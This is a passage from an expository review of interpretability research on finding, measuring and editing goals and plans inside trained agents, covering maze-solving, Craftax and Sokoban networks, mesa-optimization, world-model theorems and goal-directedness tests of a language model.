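A simpler check is to measure the relevant ability separately. If the robot steers round people in the warehouse but doesn't slow down for them, it can evidently see them. Everitt and colleagues developed a similar approach for language models. They first estimate what an agent can do, then measure how fully it uses those abilities on a given task. The check is less clear-cut when the ability is recognition. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed place might not recognize the coin elsewhere. We could describe that as a failure to recognize coins, or as evidence that its goal was only ever "a coin beside the end wall".

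An agent's beliefs can also mislead an observer who knows its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants patients to do well. They construct two possible models of how the treatments work. In both, treatment 1 helps three patients in five and treatment 0 helps two in five, and the models also agree on how the results go together with blood pressure. No record of ordinary patients could tell the two apart. Now suppose that another drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at a certain level:

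| Patients helped when the drug fixes blood pressure | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One possible model | 4 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| The other | 2 in 5 | 4 in 5 |

If two AIs want the same thing but each believes a different one of the two models, one will prefer treatment 1 and the other treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the observed behaviour limits the AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0, on a scale from −1 to 1, to between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes preferences for either treatment, so the behaviour doesn't show which one the AI will choose.

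This calculation assumes that the AI maximizes expected utility, that the observer knows what it is maximizing, and that the AI is right about the effects of its actions in the original setting. The range widens if the AI pursues a proxy that is usually but not always satisfied when patients do well. In one version of the example, the proxy is satisfied in at least 90 percent of those cases, and the range becomes −0.64 to 0.82. If nobody knows how the proxy relates to patients' health, the observer can't rule anything out from the records. The same is true if the AI learns that its environment has changed but neither it nor the observer knows how.

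### Can behaviour settle what the goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with unusual cases, such as a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. No route is better than any other, so searching looks the same as wandering at random. MEG gives both a score of zero, but they point out that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze. If the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the researchers' definitions of their variables determine whether the mouse counts as pursuing the hole.

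Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat now or only to have the cheese for later. We can always add another condition to the description. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each also depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a system fits the researchers' chosen model, not a property of the system itself. They accept that such scores can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions.

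One reply is that more varied tests can rule out some descriptions of the goal. Researchers can replace the cheese with another piece, feed the mouse beforehand, or let it take cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow. Langosco and colleagues ran this kind of test on an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. The test with the permeable wall likewise distinguished "run right" from "go to the wall". Bellot and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the limits on an AI's behaviour in a new environment become tighter if the AI also understands the effects of its actions in other environments that the observer has recorded.

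Varied tests never reduce the list to a single description, but an explanation only needs to be as precise as its use requires. The manager who wants to send the robot to the warehouse has to know whether it slows for people away from doorways. The manager can find out later whether it avoids harming people or merely avoids touching them, when there is a job in which those goals would lead to different behaviour.

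## Finding and editing a goal inside a maze-solving network

The manager could learn from behavioural tests where the robot slows down, but not whether anything in its network stands for people or for how much hitting them matters. In the same study as the CoinRun agent that ran past moved coins, Langosco and colleagues trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, an early attempt to find a goal inside a trained policy. They believed they were the first to pinpoint a representation of a goal in a trained policy network.

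This network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, a design common in image recognition. At every step it takes in a small picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put. The mouse earned 10 points for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers later put the cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, and in a few mazes it reached neither.

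### Predicting cheese or corner

These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out the same and split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training block. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4 percent of these, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often.

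To do better, they used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Three distances went into the final version:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The regression correctly predicted 82.4 percent of outcomes in mazes not used to fit it, making nearly two fifths fewer errors than the baseline. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased.

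Distances in a maze tend to rise and fall together, so a regression can attribute an effect to the wrong one. Mini and colleagues started with eleven measurements and kept these three because their effects never changed direction over 2,000 refits. They also compared two mazes that had the same straight-line distances but different route lengths to the cheese. The network was far less likely to turn towards the cheese when the route was long, which is some experimental evidence that route length affects the choice.

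### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional network processes an image as a stack of grids called channels. Each number in a channel, called an activation, describes one patch of the image, so a high activation at the top left of a channel is a response to something at the top left of the maze. About halfway through this network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues put the cheese in different places and looked at pictures of the channels. In 11 channels, including channel 55, the pattern of activations moved with the cheese.

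This shows that the channels carry the cheese's position, but the network might make no use of it. The researchers tested this by resampling activations, a form of activation patching:

1. They ran the network on a maze and noted its most probable move at the decision square.
2. They ran it on another maze, with different walls, and recorded the activations in the 11 channels.
3. They ran it on the first maze again, but overwrote the 11 channels with the recorded activations and left the other 117 alone.
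4. They checked whether the most probable move had changed.

If the 11 channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the preferred move in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in different places and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

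The gap between these figures is good evidence that the network uses the position recorded in these channels. We shouldn't expect the 40 percent to be 100, because the old and new positions may lie along the same branch of the maze, or the mouse may be heading for the corner either way. The 11 percent means that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position.

A second measurement was less favourable. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping the 11 channels changed the probabilities by an average of 1.26 percent when the cheese's position was random and 0.88 percent when it was the same. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. The cheese-tracking channels therefore had more influence than the others, but most of their effect on this measure appeared even when the cheese's position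 was the same. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's position. They suggest that they may have picked channels with large effects of every kind, and note that many small changes can produce the same average as a few at pivotal squares.

### Changing one number

If the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, then writing a false position into that channel should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on a single maze. In the successful cases, the mouse ignored the real cheese and navigated the maze to the area they had marked. This is much better evidence that the channel guides the mouse than if the edit had only disrupted its movement, as nerves disrupted the climber's grip in Davidson's example.

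In other mazes the edit failed. To see how often it worked, the researchers took the cheese out, marked each square in turn, and calculated the probability the network gave each step of the direct route there. They took the geometric mean over the steps so they could compare short routes with long ones. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average result was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 1.3 percent of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6 percent of the time. It could still get there after a few wrong moves, so the edits were more effective than those percentages suggest. It was harder to send the mouse to squares further from the route to the top-right corner.

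Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways of responding to cheese that the researchers did not find.

### Where the cheese is and how much it matters

A channel that marks the cheese's location resembles a belief, like Larry's belief that Gus the barber could give him a haircut. A reward weight, which represents how much the cheese matters, is more like Larry's desire for the haircut.

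An experimenter can tell a belief from a goal by editing one of them and checking whether the agent's trade-offs change. If we convince Larry that Gus has moved his shop across town, he may go there or decide it's too far, but he wants the haircut as much as before. If we make him care less about his hair, he will still know where the shop is, but he'll be less willing to travel any distance to get there.

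By this test the 11 channels are belief-like. When Mini and colleagues inserted activations from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to the cheese's location in that maze. When the cheese in the source maze was far from the corner, the mouse often ignored that location and carried on to the corner, much as it ignores real cheese in such places. The edit changed where the cheese seemed to be, but the mouse still chose between cheese and corner in its usual way, so whatever determines that choice seems to be outside these channels.

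Vectors made by subtracting one set of activations from another might change the trade-off instead. To make the "cheese vector", the researchers ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at the start, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They could then add this vector to the network's activations, or subtract it, at every step the mouse took.

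The researchers made the "top-right vector" from two versions of a maze, one with an extra passage leading further up into the corner. Turner, who supervised the study, writes in a separate post that the idea came from noticing that such a passage made the mouse more likely to go to the top right.

| | Effect of subtracting it | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector | The mouse goes for the cheese much less | No change in how much it goes for the cheese |
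| Top-right vector | No change in how much it goes for the corner | The mouse goes for the corner more |

Subtracting the cheese vector clearly shifts the mouse's choices away from cheese. It seems to do this by removing the signal that there is cheese at a particular place, which is another change to something like a belief. In many mazes, though not in a few, the result was the same as hiding the cheese from the network. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If subtracting the vector had reduced the value of cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was.

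The failure of addition supports the same conclusion. At the start square, adding the vector doubles whatever difference the cheese makes to the activations. If the strength of that signal acted as a reward weight in the network, the mouse should have gone for the cheese more often, and it could have done so in plenty of mazes. The later layers may stop responding once the signal reaches a certain strength, but even then the signal isn't behaving like a weight.

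The top-right vector is a better candidate for something desire-like. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the corner and that adding the vector raises it. Turner reports that a vector made in one maze often worked in mazes with different walls, that adding half the vector could have a smaller effect, and that adding it while subtracting the cheese vector could produce both effects at once. The mouse still behaved fairly sensibly with the vector at 10 times its normal strength, but not at 20 times.

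But the two mazes used to compute the vector have different walls, so the vector may encode that there is an open path to the top right. That would again be closer to a belief than a goal, and it would draw the mouse to the corner without changing how much the corner matters to it. Subtracting the vector also had almost no effect, whereas we can lower a reward weight as easily as we can raise it. Turner could not explain why the vectors worked in only one direction.

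The same ambiguity arises in a later study of an agent with several things to collect. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarizes a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town about a network that plays Heist, a game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. In a test maze with no locks, the agent could go straight to any of the four objects, but it still went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key 94 percent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52 percent of the time. The agent could still find its way around the maze after these changes.

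The agent's preference changed although no object moved. This looks like a change of desire, but adding 4.8 may instead make the network respond as though the agent already had the blue key, because activations in that layer normally rise whenever the agent collects something. An agent that has the blue key should go for the green one. The thesis also cautions that edits of this size push the activations outside their normal range and may work by a different mechanism from the one the network uses to select targets.

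Studying agents that take instructions would help, because researchers could change what an agent is supposed to do without changing the scene. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, released in 2026, provides 140 such agents for the game Minecraft, all based on an OpenAI agent called VPT, and software for examining them. Researchers could compare activations from one scene under two instructions with activations from two scenes under one instruction. Beliefs and goals are easy to confuse. VPT killed villagers who were standing under leaves, apparently because it mistook them for tree trunks. *MultiSTEVE-1s* calls this a striking case of goal misgeneralization, but an agent that wanted only wood and misidentified the villagers would have done the same.

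### Can one reward function describe the mouse?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple context-dependent goals". This may seem to rule out explaining the mouse by a single reward function, but a fixed reward can also produce choices that vary with the situation. Suppose the cheese is worth 10 and the corner 15, the mouse can have only one of them, and the discount factor is 0.95 per step:

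| | Value of cheese | Value of corner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese 4 steps away, corner 20 | 8.1 | 5.4 | Cheese |
| Cheese 15 steps away, corner 10 | 4.6 | 9.0 | Corner |

The weights are the same in both rows, so the mouse's distance-dependent choice is consistent with a fixed reward.

This calculation fits the details less well. It gives the distance to the corner as much weight as the distance to the cheese. But when Mini and colleagues predicted the mouse's choice from only the distance between the decision square and the corner, they were right 70.8 to 71.2 percent of the time, depending on how they measured the distance, which is slightly worse than always guessing "cheese".

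The distance between the cheese and the corner was the most useful of the three. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy from 82.4 to 75.9 percent, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The calculation does not include this distance. Nor can it simply be a proxy for the mouse's distance from the corner. A mouse farther from the corner should be more willing to settle for cheese, but the mouse went for the cheese less often as the distance between the cheese and the corner grew.

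Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese shouldn't matter to a discounting agent, because a mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suspect that it does matter, but they are less sure of this than of the effect of route length. When they repeated the regression on 13 networks with training blocks of different sizes, a longer route made the mouse less likely to get the cheese in all 13, while a greater straight-line distance did so in only nine. Even if the effect is real, it may come from the network's beliefs rather than its reward. The network could have a fixed reward but estimate route length badly because it relies partly on straight-line distance.

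We could make the single reward function fit more of the mouse's choices by complicating it, for instance by making cheese worth more when it is near the corner. With enough additions it would fit every choice, but the reward that restated how often the delivery robot took each action also fit every choice, and it explained nothing. To be an explanation, a reward function would have to be fairly simple and predict the mouse's choices in new mazes better than the three distances do.

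The mouse's training suggests a different explanation. In training, the cheese was always near the corner, so moving towards it earned reward only there. The network may have learned both to head for the top right and to approach cheese, with the pull towards cheese stronger in mazes that more closely resemble the training mazes. That would explain why the distance between the cheese and the corner matters, without the network representing what cheese is worth. "It went to the corner because it values the corner more than the cheese" would then describe only one maze, and someone who relied on it would often be wrong about what the mouse does in the next.

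### Trying to change goals in Craftax

In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, Bush and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with an agent that has many more things to do. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, and earns rewards by gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. Many tasks depend on earlier ones; a pickaxe, for example, requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Researchers had already found planning inside a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and Bush and colleagues hoped that Craftax would encourage planning that they could direct at different goals. They trained a network of about 5 million weights for a billion steps and describe their results as preliminary.

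They first looked for goals in the activations. They trained linear probes to read off four things that might reflect what the agent was trying to do:

- the next achievement it would earn a reward for
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
- the next square in view that it would interact with

The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's raw observation and none of the network's activations. In Craftax, what an agent can see and what it is carrying often make the best next move obvious, so a probe can predict the move without detecting a goal in the network. Steering the activations along the directions the probes had found did not make the agent switch to other goals.

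Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The probes alone can't support such a strong conclusion. A network computes its activations from its observations, so the activations can't contain information about its next task that the observations lack. If both kinds of probe do equally well, the success of the first kind isn't evidence of an internal goal, but the network could still compute one and use it. The failed steering is more direct evidence against the goals they tested, though it would have missed a goal stored in some other form.

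Their second approach changed the network's weights instead of its activations. They trained a copy of the agent further with a reward for a single task, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, while penalizing changes to the weights. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured how well it did at the new task over 1,000 episodes.

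Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 percent of the total, was enough to make the original agent do as well as the retrained copy. The researchers tried this with 12 tasks. The weights that changed most for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar skills. Retraining for the same task in different random worlds also changed many of the same weights. When they transplanted the weights for two tasks together, the agent mostly pursued both.

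The transplants show that changing a small set of weights can change what the agent pursues. The sets may be small partly because the penalty discouraged widespread changes. The new reward affected the agent through further training, so the result is evidence that training with that reward caused the altered agent's behaviour. It doesn't show that the original agent had an internal objective that the researchers found and replaced.

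Bush and colleagues consider whether the transplanted weights might evaluate how good each action is for a particular goal or strengthen reflexes, such as mining coal whenever it is nearby. They think reflexes are more likely than long-range planning, but call the evidence inconclusive on whether the agent has goal information that researchers could edit. They also found no common set of weights that they could use for any goal. Each set was specific to one task, so making the agent pursue a new task meant first training a copy on it.

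## Checking whether a puzzle-solving network plans toward its goal

The Craftax agent may have acted mostly on reflex. A goal best explains an agent's choices if some process inside the agent works out where actions lead and selects the ones that lead to the goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A training procedure is an optimizer, and it may produce a network that is also an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer or learned optimizer. Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on its behaviour.

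### A game with irreversible mistakes

One of the best-understood candidates plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. A typical training reward is

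reward = 10 × (level finished) + 1 × (box pushed onto a target) − 1 × (box pushed off a target) − 0.1 × (step taken)

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network design that plays Sokoban very well. It has three convolutional layers with a memory and runs through them three times before each move. Its training is model-free, meaning the engineers give it neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching through moves. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy, with 1.29 million weights. Its success rate rose by 4.7 percent when they had it process the opening position for six extra steps before moving. Extra time should help a network that plans, but it might also help one that uses complicated rules of thumb.

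### Decoding a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and trained linear probes to answer two questions about each square from the activations at that square alone:

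- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

These probes did far better than probes given only the board. In Craftax the two kinds of probe had done equally well, so the Sokoban result is much better evidence that the network works out its future moves. Across a whole board, the probes' predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate. In some levels the plan began with an obvious route that would not work, then switched to a longer one that would, which suggests that the network was evaluating its plans.

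Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans guide behaviour by building 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by either kind of route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then used the probes to edit the activations, marking the squares on the short route as "never" and pointing the agent or box towards the start of the long route. They left the network to work out the rest of the long route. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved 98.8 percent of the walking levels and 80.6 percent of the pushing levels by the long route, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent for random edits of similar size. The edited agent still finished the puzzle, so the edits had redirected it without disrupting its play.

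These were simple levels with two obvious options. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in difficult standard levels. Edits based on a probe for box movement worked 49.3 percent of the time on average, and those based on a probe for the agent's own movement only 7.1 percent. Some of the attempted moves would have trapped a box, and edits toward those moves tended to fail. When an attempt counted as successful if any alternative move worked, the success rates rose to 82.5 and 20.7 percent. Once the researchers stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed it.

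### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the same network makes its plans. They inspected all 96 of its main channels, each a grid laid over the board, like the maze network's channels. In 20 channels, a high activation on a square means that a box there will later be pushed in the channel's direction, such as right. Ten others mark the agent's own later steps in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. The other 37 mark things such as targets or the next move, or have no clear role.

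Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead. The network can therefore plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

The network builds its routes with kernels, small grids of weights that calculate the activation on a square from the squares around it. The process has four parts:

1. Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the agent by marking the first few squares of possible paths.
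2. Other kernels lengthen these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path mostly turns where it can't continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a path from growing into them. The kernels that lengthen paths also carry these negative values back along a path that has hit a wall. This erases it and lets another path take its place.
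4. Where short-term paths in different directions compete for a square, each suppresses the others and the strongest survives.

The kernels in the second step mark the square each move would lead to, so the network has learned part of a model of the game without anyone giving it one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by intervening on the network. In one large level, a path growing backwards from the target took a wrong turn and hit a wall. The network normally erased this path and found the right one, but when the researchers made the negative activations at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. In another level, which had two equally good routes, removing the weights that link the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

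They also used their account to fix a failure. On zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, the activations faded before the paths joined. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. Four other networks, trained separately, had developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

To measure how much the network relies on stored paths, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, then let the network recompute those channels from what remained.

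| Channels erased | Reduction in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Erasing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the 37 other channels, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. This shows that the network depends on information stored in the path channels. To show that the information works as a plan, an experiment has to redirect the agent by editing that information.

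### Predicting a move and causing it

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore edited the path channels directly at 10,000 moments in ordinary play and compared the results with those of the earlier probe-based edits. An edit succeeded if it could make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to make.

| What the edit changed | Success when editing channels | Success when using a probe |
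|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |
| Both | 88.1% | not reported |

The scores for agent movement are lower partly because those channels affect the agent only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. Edits to the channels for the next move succeeded 99.7 percent of the time in the best case. But those channels feed the output almost directly, so that success is little evidence of planning.

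Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found "a predictive, not causal representation". Training rewards a probe for using any activation that helps it predict a move, including activations that accompany the move without influencing it. An edit based on the probe therefore changes irrelevant channels along with relevant ones. This explanation fits the results for agent movement well. But for box movement, the two scores are close enough that their margins of error overlap, and Bush and colleagues had also redirected their agent with probes. A probe can find activations that guide behaviour, activations that only accompany it, or a mixture, and its accuracy doesn't show which. For example, the probe for agent movement predicted future moves fairly well but was poor at changing them.

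The same problem arises in language models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes plans that a probe can detect from places in the network where an intervention changes the output. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found action values that could be decoded from a model but often did not determine what it did.

Finding the causes also seems to be harder. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether and how it plans. Without internet access, the teams recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings Du and Chung had extracted from Bush and colleagues' paper. They did better on the probes than on the interventions, and missed that the network searches from both ends. The agents' underlying models may have seen that paper in training, though rival systems built on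 the same models recovered at most 19.2 percent of the findings.

### Where is the cost of a step?

If the network plans, its reward weights might be part of the planning process. Taufeeque and colleagues think the path channels work partly like a value function. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation. Both spread along the paths, and the network keeps the path with the higher activation.

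The network's activations don't seem to include the penalty of 0.1 per step. If they did, a longer path should have a lower value, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no such reduction. The network usually takes the shorter route because paths grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one connects first and suppresses the others. Similarly, water poured into two pipes comes out of the shorter one first, although nothing in the pipes measures their length.

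They tested this in a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 steps long and the other 7. They started the network with both routes marked in its path channels, except for the last two squares of each. The network completed both and kept the longer one, which had reached the target with stronger activation. When they instead left three squares unmarked on the long route and two on the short one, it kept the short one. The long route earns 0.6 points less under the training reward, so a planner that subtracted 0.1 per step would have picked the short route both times. This was a single level with an artificial starting point, but it distinguishes two explanations that we can't tell apart from ordinary play alone.

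"It takes short routes because every step carries a penalty" is therefore doubtful as an account of how the network chooses a route. A better explanation is that the shorter path usually connects first.

The training claim may still be true. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) noticed that the agent often walks in a circle at the start of a level, despite a penalty of 0.1 per step. Its decoded plan improves faster during these circles, and about three quarters of the early ones disappear if the researchers make it wait six steps first. They also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often these networks stood still instead of circling. The step penalty therefore does shape how the agent uses its time.

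The corresponding experiment for routes would be to train networks without a step penalty and see whether their routes get longer. They might not, because the kernels can extend a path by only one square at a time whatever the reward, and that alone favours short routes.

An observer with only the game logs would probably infer a penalty per step from the short routes. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the behavioural objective, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, from the mesa-objective, which the system uses in its search. The two seem to differ in the Sokoban network. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network's critic counts the active squares in the path channels, so it may take the length of a plan into account, but the critic doesn't choose the moves.

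### Is the network a learned optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and that it therefore proves that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. A year earlier, they had used a probe to look for a value for each plan and failed to find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. The path channels supply much of what was missing, because they show partial routes growing side by side, with activations that help determine which routes survive.

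The network clearly searches, but it is less certain that its objective is "explicitly represented". The attraction of targets comes from some kernels, the preference for straight paths from the relative size of weights in others, and the preference for short routes from timing. Taufeeque and colleagues do not identify a quantity that corresponds to the 10 points for finishing a level. The network fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition if an objective spread across the process in this way counts as explicit, but fits only partly if the definition requires a separate score that the network uses.

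The looser standard is easy to meet. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier network from the same line of research, which fills in dead ends until only the path between two points remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", although it can only optimize for connecting two points.

"It pushed the box right because that leads to a target" is a well-supported claim about what caused the move. The network selects pushes by building paths between boxes and targets, and editing those paths changes the pushes in the expected way. The experiments provide no such evidence for a claim about how much the network values finishing a level compared with saving steps. The account of its planning is also incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when it switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle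 sometimes makes it choose a different route.

### Planning in a larger world

Sokoban suits this kind of research because the whole board is visible and the network's channels line up with the board's squares. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents in a less convenient game, ForageWorld. An agent sees only 9 by 11 squares of a 96-by-96 world, where it must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. At each step it earns 0.5 points if its health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one below half.

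After exploring a new world, the agents returned to places where they had found food. They tended to choose places where they had seen more cows, eaten less often and met fewer predators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could also use an agent's activations to decode its position better than chance for 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. They interpret this as memory and planning in agents that have no built-in model of the world.

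The decoding is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban edits, because knowing where an agent is now helps to predict where it will be 50 steps later, whether or not it has a plan. Simmons-Edler and colleagues rely on behaviour and decoding, and did not edit a decoded destination to see whether the agent would go somewhere else.

The representation also depended on an extra training objective, which was to predict the agent's own position. Without it, decoding fell to chance and the agents did worse in large worlds. So an explanation based only on the survival reward would leave out one cause of how these agents navigate.

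### A world model without a goal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the question mathematically. They consider agents that receive a goal as part of their input, such as reaching one place and then another, and that see the whole state of their environment. Suppose such an agent can handle every goal made up of at most n steps, with a success rate that falls short of the best possible one by at most a fraction δ. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then work out from its policy how likely each action is to lead to each next state. If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

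√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door half the time. If the robot does at least 90 percent as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 50 steps, the estimate of that probability will be within 0.11 of the true value. If the robot meets the same standard on goals of up to 5,000 steps, the estimate will be within 0.01.

The proof works by offering the agent two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices reveal the probabilities. In a small simulated environment, a version of the method recovered these probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need to model these probabilities.

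The theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove the agent uses that model to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the Sokoban network or the delivery robot, because they were trained for one task and do not receive different goals as input.

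The theorem also takes the agent's goal as given and recovers a model of the world, the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning. It therefore can't be used to identify an agent's goal. A robot that avoids people and one that chases them could have the same model of how people move.

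## Looking for value and goal signals in language models

Beliefs and goals are even harder to tell apart in a language model than in the maze network, because a language model is far larger and its activations do not line up with the squares of a board.

### Telling a goal from a belief

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers identify attitudes such as beliefs and desires from a network's mechanisms. Each attitude is directed at a proposition, which can be true or false, such as "an earthquake has struck the city". Finding the concept of an earthquake active in a network, or even the whole proposition, would not show whether the system believes the proposition or has it as a goal.

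Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a program that lists a system's attitudes as they arise. Nobody has built one for a language model. For a chess system, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A fuller version would also record which earlier attitudes helped produce each later one. In the example of Larry at the barber's, it would show whether his desire for a haircut or his desire for cream soda caused him to go.

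According to Chalmers, theories of what an internal state represents mostly rely on information (what the state correlates with in the world) and use (what the state leads the system to do). Probes provide evidence about information. To train one, researchers need to know the right answers, such as which squares of a game board hold a black tile. They have no comparable way to check what a network wants, and Chalmers says it is not obvious how to extend probing to goals. Use is a better guide to goals because, roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Evidence for a goal therefore has to come largely from interventions. Chalmers uses "goal" in a sense that covers even a thermostat, so none of this depends on whether a language model has a mind.

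### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt contains a text grid, with symbols for walls, the agent and a goal square, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chooses one move at a time. Because the objective comes from the prompt, the experimenters know what they asked the model to pursue.

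The model made more mistakes as the grids got larger and had more walls. It chose an optimal move 97.3 percent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7 percent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its accuracy. This suggests the model wasn't following a simple rule such as "go right", which would do worse on a mirrored grid.

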